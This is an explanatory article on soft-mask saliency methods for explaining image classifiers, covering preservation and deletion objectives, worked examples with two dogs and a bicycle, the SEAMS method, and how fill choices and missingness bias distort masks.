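# Soft-mask explanations of image classifiers

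## What a soft mask is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a number for every category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training sets their millions of internal weights automatically, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular photograph was classified as a cat. A soft mask partly explains the result. It assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of that pixel to keep. A search procedure adjusts these numbers until the kept pixels are enough to preserve the classifier's output, or until removing the others severely disrupts it. People then read the finished mask as a map of the regions the classifier relied on.

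A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which parts of an image it relies on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could get a perfect test score on those pictures by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. A map that highlighted the snow would reveal this.

Fong and Vedaldi introduced the learned continuous mask in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), and researchers still build on it. *SSplain* (2025) applies one to a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues apply theirs to recent image networks and to the same disease in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026).

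### Scores, probabilities and saliency maps

A classifier produces its output in two stages. The network first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In the notation of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, whose network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, the score of class c is S_c and its probability is

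P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S) over all classes).

A mask optimised for a high class probability can succeed partly by hiding a rival class. If a three-class network gives "cat" a score of 5, "dog" 3 and "bus" 1, the probability of "cat" is about 0.87. An edit that lowers the dog score to 0 and leaves the other scores alone raises that probability to about 0.98, although the picture holds no more evidence of a cat than before. Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they generated images to maximise a class, so they optimised the score instead. Among mask methods, Fong and Vedaldi use the probability, while Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the raw score.

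A soft mask is one kind of saliency map, a picture laid over the input image that shows how much each location mattered to the classifier's output for one chosen class. One photograph therefore has a separate map for each class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep for which a standard network also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

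### The mask and the composite

Write x for the image, u for a pixel position and m(u) for the mask's value there. The mask cannot simply cut pixels out, since a classifier needs a complete rectangular image. Something has to stand where the removed pixels were, and that something is the fill: a flat grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the picture, a choice that affects the result. The image that the classifier receives is the composite, a blend of original and fill in proportions set by the mask:

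composite(u) = m(u) × x(u) + (1 − m(u)) × fill(u).

A pixel of brightness 0.8 with a fill of 0.5 and a mask value m of 0.25 becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. At m = 1 the pixel is unchanged, and at m = 0 only the fill remains. Dabkowski and Gal use this formula, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that calls the fill a "reference".

Below, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. This direction can flip within a single page of the original papers, so it is worth checking each time. Fong and Vedaldi give three formulas, for a constant fill, noise and blur. In the first two, 1 keeps the pixel, but in the third the mask value m multiplies the width of the blur, so a pixel with m = 1 gets the full blur and a pixel with m = 0 stays sharp. This looks like a slip, since their objective penalizes 1 − m, which is the amount removed only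 if 1 keeps the pixel. The 2019 paper by Fong and colleagues uses 1 − m to set the blur width, which matches the usual convention.

The blur formulas in both papers also differ slightly from a true blend. At a mask value of one half, they blur the pixel at half the maximum width, whereas Dabkowski and Gal would mix the sharp pixel equally with a fully blurred one.

The way masks are displayed can also mislead readers. When the search is for a region to delete, low mask values mark the important pixels, so Fong and Vedaldi display 1 minus the mask. In 3,558 animal photographs, they found lower mask values at the eyes than at the feet and concluded that the eyes mattered more.

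### Why the values are not just 0 or 1

A mask is meant to show which pixels the classifier needs. Fong and colleagues begin by defining it as binary, with each pixel either in or out. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks, a number with 15,105 digits. No computer can try them all, and a binary mask offers little guidance on which to try next. Flipping one pixel may barely change the classifier's score, and if flipping a thousand changes it, the score doesn't show which of them mattered.

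When mask values can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the composite varies smoothly with the mask, and so does the classifier's score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives when engineers train a network, can then compute in one pass how the score would respond to a small change in each of the 50,176 mask values. Each round of the search builds the composite, runs the classifier on it, computes the derivatives and slightly adjusts every mask value in the direction that improves the objective, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. This is gradient descent, or gradient ascent if the objective is something to maximise. Mathematicians call the switch from a yes-or-no variable to a continuous one a relaxation.

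Depending on where it starts, a search of this kind can stop at a mask that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The mask may also contain intermediate values, which are hard to interpret. A value of 0.5 means that the composite contained a half-faded pixel, not that the pixel is half as important as one with a value of 1. Recent methods therefore tend to push the values towards 0 or 1. Trędowicz and colleagues divide a limited total among the pixels and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. They report masks that are nearly binary, with only a narrow band of intermediate values at the edges.

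### One gradient step by hand

A one-class classifier of four-pixel images is enough to show the mechanism. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel brightnesses, with weights 2, 3, −1 and 0. An intact image with brightnesses 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.3.

Take black (brightness 0) as the fill, so that the composite is simply mask times image. The goal is a small set of pixels that keeps the score high, so let the objective be the score minus 0.5 times the sum of the mask values. Start with every mask value at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.65. The derivative of the objective with respect to one mask value is that pixel's weight times its brightness, minus 0.5. A step of size 0.2 along the derivatives gives:

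| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Weight × brightness | Derivative | Mask before | Mask after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The score has doubled, from 0.65 to about 1.31, while the mask's total has shrunk from 2.00 to 1.86. If the steps continue, with values held between 0 and 1, the mask settles at 1, 0, 0, 0 after thirteen steps. Four pixels allow only sixteen binary masks, and checking them all confirms that this one is the best.

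The final score is 1.8, higher than the intact image's 1.3, because the mask has hidden the third pixel, which lowered the class score. Masking can also raise the score in real networks. In one example from Fong and colleagues, a porcupine photograph with about 15 per cent of its area preserved scored higher than the whole photograph.

The second pixel has the largest weight, but it is almost black, so it adds only 0.3 to the score, less than the penalty for keeping it. Fong and Vedaldi use the linear case to illustrate a general difference between derivatives with respect to the image and the mask. The derivative of the score with respect to the *image* is just the list of weights, 2, 3, −1 and 0, and is the same for every image. The derivative with respect to the *mask* also depends on the image and the fill. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, the second pixel's contribution would be 3 × (0.1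 − 0.5) = −1.2, so a pixel that mildly supported the class would become strong evidence against it.

In this toy example the derivatives never change, so computing them once is enough to find the answer. In a neural network they change as the mask changes, because each pixel's contribution depends on which others are visible. The search therefore has to recompute them at every step, and Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps for each image.

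### What soft masks are not

Occlusion is the oldest closely related method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed the classifier's output. Soft-mask methods also edit the image, but they find the shape of the covered region by search and can cover several places at once.

Gradient maps show, without editing the image, which pixels would affect the class score most if they changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass and plot its size. Trędowicz and colleagues argue that this is different from showing which pixels are enough for the prediction, because a pixel can have a large derivative even when the same information appears elsewhere in the picture. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature that changes the prediction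 substantially can also have a derivative near zero where the score has levelled off.

Class activation maps are computed from the last layers of a convolutional network, which hold a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, add these grids together, weighting each by its contribution to the chosen class, and enlarge the sum to the size of the image. The method is quick, and the cells of the summed grid add up exactly to the class score. But the grid in their networks was at most 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. They also had to remove layers from existing networks to make the method work, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

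RISE is the method most easily confused with a soft mask, since it also multiplies images by masks with values from 0 to 1. Petsiuk and colleagues draw small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly, run the classifier on each masked image, and average the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the corresponding image. A pixel's value in the final map estimates the average score across random maskings in which that pixel was visible. RISE uses no derivatives, so it works on a classifier whose internals are inaccessible. However, it does not optimise the final map as a mask, so showing the classifier only the map's brightest region is not guaranteed to preserve the score.

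The word "attention" is confusing because it has two uses. Some networks contain attention components, which learn during training to weight parts of the input, and the network uses these weights to compute its output. Petsiuk and colleagues mention an image-captioning system that works this way. A soft mask is made outside the network after training, and the classifier runs without it. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, use "attention map" for what others call a saliency map, computed on an ordinary classifier.

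A soft mask marks the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output, so it is not an outline of the object, even when it looks like one. Segmentation systems such as Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from 2023, aim to trace objects regardless of how any classifier responds to them. A soft mask may cover only part of an object, or something beside it. In Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask for a Pekinese dog covered only its face, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the spoon. The mask also depends on which classifier it explains, while a correct outline would be the same for every classifier. Trędowicz and colleagues computed masks for two networks of different design on the same photographs and measured their overlap as intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The overlap averaged 0.13 for masks that preserved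 the class probability, compared with about 0.6 for repeated searches on a single network from different random seeds.

### Four common scores

Papers on saliency maps report several standard measurements. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the highlighted region fails to match a human annotator's box around the object. The boxes usually match if their intersection over union is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' pointing game measures how often the highest point of the map lands on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion score is the average probability of the class as pixels are added to an empty or blurred canvas, most important first, so higher is better. Their deletion score is the average probability as pixels are removed from the image in the same order, so lower is better.

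Researchers disagree about how far any of these tests can be trusted, but the tests measure different things. For example, if a classifier recognised cars by the road underneath them, a map that correctly highlighted the road would do well on deletion and badly on localisation.

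## What the mask is asked to find: sufficient and destroying regions

A mask search minimises a single number, so the meaning of the finished mask depends on the formula for that number. Write f(m) for the classifier's output for the chosen class when it receives the composite made with mask m, and λ (lambda) for the price of one pixel. The preservation objective is

minimise λ × (sum of m(u) over all pixels) − f(m).

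The search pays for every pixel it keeps and gets the class score in return, so it ends with a small region that is enough on its own, surrounded by fill. The deletion objective is

minimise λ × (sum of 1 − m(u) over all pixels) + f(m).

The search for a destroying region is penalized for every pixel it removes, so it ends with a mostly intact image in which the classifier no longer detects the class. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the searches for sufficient and destroying regions as two "games" played on the image.

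Dabkowski and Gal call the results the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. In their example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed only one animal, including part of its face with the whiskers. The classifier was over 90 per cent confident that this was a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal thought a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region was much larger and covered the evidence for all the seals.

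Both objectives trade size against score, so the regions they find depend on λ. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives definitions that don't use λ. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier's top class stays the same when fill replaces every other pixel, and no smaller set inside it has this property. A set is necessary if replacing it with fill changes the top class, and no smaller set inside it has this property. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. Kelly and Chockler prove that checking whether a given set meets any of these definitions is co-NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. In practice, they rank the pixels and add them one by one until the conditions hold.

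Preserving a network's top class takes much less of the image than preserving its confidence in that class. Across three networks, Kelly and Chockler's sufficient sets averaged about 4 per cent of the image, while their complete explanations, which also had to match the original confidence, averaged about 53 per cent. One network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Given only the sufficient set, it kept the label, but its confidence fell to 0.04.

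### Both tests in one formula

Dabkowski and Gal looked for a region that does well on both tests. High mask values mark the region, and the objective has four terms:

L(m) = λ₁ × TV(m) + λ₂ × AV(m) − log f(m) + λ₃ × f(1 − m)^λ₄.

TV(m) is the total variation, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It keeps the mask smooth, which makes it harder to fool the classifier with a fine pattern. AV(m) is the average mask value and limits the size of the region.

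The third term is the preservation test, with f now a probability. The term is 0 at a probability of 1, about 0.11 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.01, so the penalty for losing the class altogether is large. The last term is the deletion test. The inverted mask 1 − m removes the marked region, and f(1 − m) is the probability that remains. The exponent λ₄ is below 1 so that even small remaining probabilities add a noticeable penalty. With an exponent of 0.3, cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the powered term from 0.25 to 0.13. Without the exponent, the same cut would lower it by only 0.009.

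For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Dabkowski and Gal list the weights as λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. The first two values were probably swapped in print. With the weights as printed, a mask that keeps the whole picture would pass both tests with almost no penalty, since its smoothness penalty is zero because it has no edges, and its size penalty is only 0.001.

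Phang, Park and Geras later compared several objectives in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) and also got their best results by combining the two tests.

### Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm

Fong and Vedaldi mostly used deletion. Their standard procedure explains GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, and runs as follows.

1. The program tries discs in the centre of the picture, with radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5. It takes the smallest disc that, when blurred out, brings the class probability at least 99 per cent of the way down to its value for a fully blurred picture. It softens the disc's edge and shrinks the result to a grid of 28 by 28 values, which is the starting mask.
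2. It enlarges the grid eight times, to 224 by 224, and smooths it with a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide.
3. It shifts the picture and the mask against each other by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3. This is the jitter. A mask that works only in exact alignment with the picture loses its effect.
4. It builds the composite, using a heavy blur as the fill, and runs the classifier to get the class probability.
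5. It adds a size penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of 1 − m, and a smoothness penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the cubed differences between neighbouring values.
6. Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, updates the 784 grid values with a learning rate of 0.1. Steps 2 to 6 repeat 300 times.

The size penalty is only 0.078 for removing all 784 cells and about 0.008 for removing a tenth of them. The search will therefore remove another tenth of the picture if doing so lowers the class probability by just one percentage point, as long as the smoothness penalty doesn't rise.

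Fong and Vedaldi explain why they prefer deletion in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*. They compared masks from the two objectives by eye, on a page of examples and without measurements, and found the deletion masks better. A picture always contains some evidence for the class that a search can delete. But if the classifier gives the class a low score to begin with, a preservation search has to amplify weak evidence, and it may create artefacts to do so. A few of their preservation masks also suffered from numerical instability.

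### The spoon, the truck and the animals' eyes

Fong and Vedaldi used the finished masks to form hypotheses about the classifier, and then tested some of them by editing the picture directly.

To check the mask on the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph, they perturbed the spoon and the jar of sauce by hand and found that perturbing the spoon suppressed the class more. They suggest this is because ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they examined, though they gave no count. The test supports the claim that this classifier used the spoon in this picture, but the explanation based on training data remains a plausible guess.

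In the truck example, Fong and Vedaldi compare their mask with a saliency map from a variant of Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop. That map highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their own mask, which covered the upper half of the truck, strongly suppressed the class. They chose these boxes by hand. In a larger test, they fitted boxes around the regions that various methods highlighted and blurred the contents. On average, their masks needed the smallest boxes to suppress the class by 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent. The deletion objective optimises for roughly this, so the result mainly confirms that the search works.

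The eyes-versus-feet test started from an impression that masks on animals covered faces more than feet. Fong and Vedaldi took 76 animal classes with at least ten photographs each in which eyes and feet were marked, and averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each mark. The values were lower at the eyes in all 76 classes. The average value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

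The result applies to the head as a whole, because one cell of the mask covers 8 by 8 pixels even before smoothing, and a 5-pixel window cannot separate an eye from the face around it. The classifier no longer recognised the animal when the face was gone and the feet were still in view, so the feet were not enough by themselves. They may still have added to the score while the face was visible.

### Two dogs

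The harder cases are pictures that contain the same evidence twice. For example, a picture of 100 pixels might contain two dogs of 10 pixels each. The classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if either dog is visible and 0.05 if neither is. The penalty is 0.01 per pixel. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the mask keeps or removes each dog whole.

The table gives the loss for each possible marked region, which is the region that preservation keeps and deletion removes. The last column is a simple version of the combined objective, calculated as the size penalty, minus the score with only the marked region visible, plus the score with the marked region removed.

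| Marked region | Preservation | Deletion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| One dog | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Both dogs | −0.70 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Whole picture | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

Preservation keeps only one dog, because the second adds 0.10 to the penalty and nothing to the score. Chance determines which dog it keeps. Deletion has to remove both dogs, because removing only one leaves the score unchanged.

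Deletion is also harder to carry out. Removing one dog from the untouched picture raises the loss from 0.90 to 1.00, and the loss falls below its starting value only when the second dog is removed too. A search that accepts only changes that lower the loss would therefore stay at the untouched picture and return an empty mask. Gradient descent has the same difficulty as long as fading a few dog pixels leaves the score at 0.9, because the only derivative then comes from the size penalty, which favours keeping everything. Real networks respond more gradually, and fading both dogs together may lower the score a little, so a search won't necessarily stall here.

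The search avoids this trap if it begins with the whole picture removed. The loss then starts at 1.05 and falls steadily to 0.25, as restoring each background pixel lowers it by 0.01. Fong and Vedaldi's starting disc has the same effect because it suppresses the class before the first step. They also tried random and uniform starting masks and found that the disc worked best.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reviews several years of work on such methods at Oregon State University and reports that direct optimisation of the deletion objective suffered badly from local optima. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, describe a related weakness in their method for very large images, such as microscope slides, which removes one square at a time and subdivides the squares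 whose removal changes the score most. They warn that redundant evidence can make a square look unimportant even though its contents contribute to the prediction. If the two dogs were in different squares, removing either square alone would not change the score.

### What "important" means when evidence repeats

Suppose an image shows two dogs, and either is enough for the classifier to recognize the class. If a part is important only when removing it lowers the score, neither dog is important, even though removing both would leave the classifier without evidence. If being enough by itself makes a part important, both dogs are, but a preservation mask shows only one. A low value in a preservation mask therefore doesn't mean that the classifier didn't use the pixel. Similarly, a pixel that a deletion mask removes may have little effect on the score when the rest of the evidence stays.

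The pattern reverses when the classifier needs several parts together. Suppose it gives a bicycle a score of 0.9 when both the wheels and the handlebars are visible, and 0.05 otherwise. Each part again covers 10 pixels. Preservation has to keep both parts, while deletion succeeds by removing either one, at a loss of 0.15. Here preservation is the search that can stall, because adding only the wheels to an empty picture raises the loss from −0.05 to 0.05.

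The combined objective has the same four losses for the bicycle as for the dogs: 0.85, 0.10, −0.65 and 0.15. Its mask marks both parts in each picture, so it is more complete than the mask from preservation alone, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs both parts or only one. Running preservation and deletion separately and comparing the two masks would show this. Averaging over random masks, as RISE does, would not, because if each part is visible half the time, showing one part raises the average score by 0.425 in both pictures.

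Deletion has to touch both dogs because every destroying region must overlap every sufficient region. If a destroying region and a sufficient region shared no pixels, removing the first would leave the second in view, and the classifier would still recognise the class. Kelly and Chockler prove this for monotonic classifiers, which never lose a class when more of the picture becomes visible.

Real classifiers are not monotonic. In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph as "ladybug" from a small set of its pixels, switched to "adolescent newt" when 10 or 20 more were added (the paper gives both figures), and returned to "ladybug" for the whole picture. For such networks, the overlap is only a tendency, and a region that is sufficient against a plain fill may stop being sufficient when more of the original image surrounds it.

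How often evidence repeats in real photographs depends on the data. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal combinations of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80 per cent of the pictures. In their widest search, 18 per cent of the pictures had two or more sufficient regions with no patch in common, and 31 per cent did if the regions could share one patch. The paper also reports an average of nearly two non-overlapping regions per picture, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 79 per cent of pictures had just one. The percentages are more plausible than the average, and Li later repeated the figure of about 30 per cent.

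These numbers come from an older network and a coarse grid, and the search could miss regions. Still, they show that a single mask leaves something out for a sizeable minority of pictures. Li describes a school bus that the classifier recognised from a small patch, and just as confidently with that patch removed. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) likewise argue in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that one explanation per picture severely limits insight into a classifier, and they built a tool that returns several.

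Medical images may be different. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiple explanations did not occur in either of its datasets, brain scans and photographs of skin lesions.

Showing people several sufficient regions helps them predict a classifier's behaviour. Shitole and colleagues gave participants two copies of a picture with different parts hidden and asked which copy the classifier would score higher. According to Li, ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference to the answers. A diagram showing several sufficient regions, and how confidence fell as patches were removed, raised accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent, but participants took about 70 per cent longer to use it. All the test pictures had multiple explanations, so the gain would presumably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

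### SEAMS: preserving an output instead of maximising it

The preservation objective above has a misleading name, because it rewards a higher score without limit, even one above the intact picture's. SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, measures preservation more literally. It computes some output g of the network on the original picture, holds that value fixed, and penalises any departure from it in either direction:

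minimise the average of |g(composite) − g(original)|² + 2 × α.

The number α is a budget for the mask, and the search adjusts it along with the mask. Each pixel has an unrestricted number, which a smooth function turns into a positive value u. The program divides u by its average over the picture, multiplies by α and caps the result at 1. Raising u at one pixel therefore slightly lowers the mask values of all the others. At a budget of 0.02, a pixel is fully visible only if its u is at least 50 times the average.

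The fill mixes a heavily blurred copy of the picture with a "distractor", a copy that the program has rotated, swirled, recoloured and partly blanked out. The distractor's share in a fully removed pixel equals α, so it starts at a quarter and shrinks with the budget. The program also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the composite before the network receives it. One search takes 2,000 steps.

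The output g can be any quantity that has derivatives. Trędowicz and colleagues use three, the first of which is the probability of a class. The other two come from inside a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. It also computes an extra token, the CLS embedding, that summarises the whole picture. SEAMS can preserve either the CLS embedding or all the patch tokens.

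The mask depends heavily on which of the network's outputs it explains. On ten test pictures with a small vision transformer, the average budget was 0.017 for the class probability, 0.063 for the patch tokens and 0.086 for the summary. In a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, the network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for ice cream covered the white scoop, the mask for chocolate sauce covered the brown drizzle, and the mask for the summary covered both. A label such as "what the network used" is therefore incomplete without the output.

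SEAMS behaves as preservation does in the two-dogs example. In pictures of strawberries or rows of monitors, its masks covered only one or a few of the objects, while a sensitivity-based method highlighted them all. Trędowicz and colleagues rightly say that this follows from looking for a sufficient region. But a mask that highlights one strawberry doesn't mean the network overlooked the others.

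### Do repeated searches and different networks agree?

If several regions meet the search's criterion, each run might return a different one. Trędowicz and colleagues got the overlap figures quoted earlier by running SEAMS with five random seeds on each of two networks, a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. In a separate check on 100 pictures, they replaced all of a trained network's weights with random values and ran the search again. The correlation in the table compares mask values pixel by pixel, and the ranges cover the three outputs.

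| Masks compared | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, different seeds | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Two trained networks | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Trained and randomised network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The seeds change only the distractors, the blur and the random crops, so the high agreement between them shows that this randomness matters little. According to the published algorithm, every search starts from the same uniform mask, so the agreement doesn't show that a search starting on the left dog would end up at the same place as one starting on the right.

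Trędowicz and colleagues read the low agreement between architectures as a sign that the two networks rely on different evidence. The randomisation check makes the correlations harder to interpret. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cats or buses, so its correlation of 0.28 with a trained network presumably comes from the picture and the search procedure. The correlation between two trained networks is hardly any higher, at 0.27 to 0.33, so correlation alone gives little sign that they share any learned evidence.

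Intersection over union, which counts only pixels with mask values above one half, gives a different result. Masks from the trained networks overlap about three times as much as masks from a trained and a randomised network. Two regions that each covered 1.5 per cent of the image would score below 0.01 if placed at random. The trained networks therefore share some of their evidence, though most of the selected pixels differ.

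Two networks can have different masks without depending on different things, because either region might be sufficient for both networks and the search returns only one. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this by keeping the 10 per cent of pixels that one network's mask ranked highest and giving them to the other network. Pixels chosen for the vision transformer gave an average class probability of 59 per cent on that network and 54 per cent on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny gave 68 per cent there and 60 per cent on the transformer. Most of what was sufficient for one network was sufficient for the other, which suggests that redundancy is at least part of the explanation. But the margin over chance is modest, since randomly scattered pixels gave 44 per cent on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 52 per cent on the transformer. Random pixels do this well because the test fills gaps by interpolating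 between visible pixels, which reconstructs much of the picture when those pixels are evenly scattered.

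## What replaces the hidden pixels

A mask can only replace pixels with a fill, so it describes how the classifier responds to that particular fill, and a different fill can produce a different mask. Even setting a pixel to zero gives it a colour rather than removing it. That colour is black, or mid-grey in networks that first subtract the average colour from their input.

Dabkowski and Gal call the clues that a fill adds by accident "introduced evidence". If the fill is plain green, the classifier may treat it as grass and assign a higher probability to "giraffe", because giraffes often appear with grass in photographs.

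### The common fills

A constant fill gives every hidden pixel the same colour, usually black or the average colour of the training photographs. People tend to see the filled area as empty, but a network may not. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, images containing only fill. The network predicted some class with high confidence for several of the eight fills they tried.

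A noise fill replaces each hidden pixel with a random value. This thoroughly destroys the original content, but Fong and Vedaldi found that a mask search can create artefacts more easily with noise or a constant colour than with blur, because those fills allow sharp contrasts.

Blur is gentler because it keeps the picture's colours and coarse shapes, but it may therefore remove too little. Dabkowski and Gal point to seashores and mountains, which remain recognisable when blurred. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, and their classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. So for some pictures, the classifier can still detect the class even when the mask blurs the entire image.

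Choosing the fill at random from a mixture prevents the mask from adapting to one fill. Each time Dabkowski and Gal build a composite, they choose with equal probability between a strongly blurred copy of the photograph and a random colour with noise added. They report that this greatly improved their masks. Trędowicz and colleagues use a mixture of blur and distractors that requires no collection of reference pictures.

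The remaining methods estimate the hidden content from what is still visible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes one that needs little computation. It treats each hidden pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, solves the resulting equations for all hidden pixels together and adds noise. Inpainting uses a generative model, trained to complete photographs with missing regions, to fill in something plausible, such as more lawn where a dog was.

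Agarwal and Nguyen compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced everything inside each bird's outline and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Fill inside the outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more of the evidence than blur or grey, and noise removed the most. But these percentages don't distinguish errors caused by missing evidence from errors caused by the strange patch that replaced it. Some correct answers may also come from the background or from the bird's silhouette, which stays visible under every fill except inpainting.

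### Missingness bias

Grey and black patches can change a prediction even when they hide nothing important. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When they left the car visible and greyed out scattered pieces of the background, the probability fell to 0.003.

Jain, Salman and colleagues named this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With a quarter of each picture missing, most of a ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with its original ones. With half missing, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. The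 predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first, so lost evidence can't be the main cause.

Vision transformers can avoid the fill because their later layers accept any number of patch tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches. The network then kept its original prediction much longer as more patches were hidden, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since a transformer also did better than the ResNet when patches were blacked out, but deleting the tokens worked better still.

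The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a widely used method, hides random sets of regions, records the classifier's scores and fits a linear formula whose weights rank the regions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top regions under two different colours agreed barely more than those from two random rankings would.

Jain and colleagues also tested a learned soft mask by running Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search on the ResNet with a 14-by-14 grid and a black fill. When they blacked out the patches that the search ranked highest, the prediction changed no faster than when they blacked out random patches. This doesn't prove that the masks were wrong, because black patches disrupt this network's predictions wherever they fall. Fong and Vedaldi also usually filled with blur instead of black. Jain and colleagues found blur less biased than plain colours,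 though it left the hidden content partly recognisable.

Deleting tokens would avoid the problem, but a soft-mask search can't use deletion directly, because a token is either present or absent and gradient descent needs values in between. The same limit applies to attention masking, which leaves the hidden token in place but stops the other tokens from attending to it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses attention masking on a model that answers questions about images.

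Another remedy is to train the classifier on pictures with gaps. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, the bias largely disappeared and LIME's rankings clearly beat random ones. However, the explanations then apply to the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a linear correction to its raw scores. This reduced the bias in its experiments, which suggests that much of the distortion is a fairly simple shift in the scores. The correction isn't intended to remove other kinds of bias.

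### Layer masking

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and the filters need a number at every position, so hidden pixels can't be deleted the way tokens can. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) proposed layer masking, which comes close to running such a network on an irregularly shaped image.

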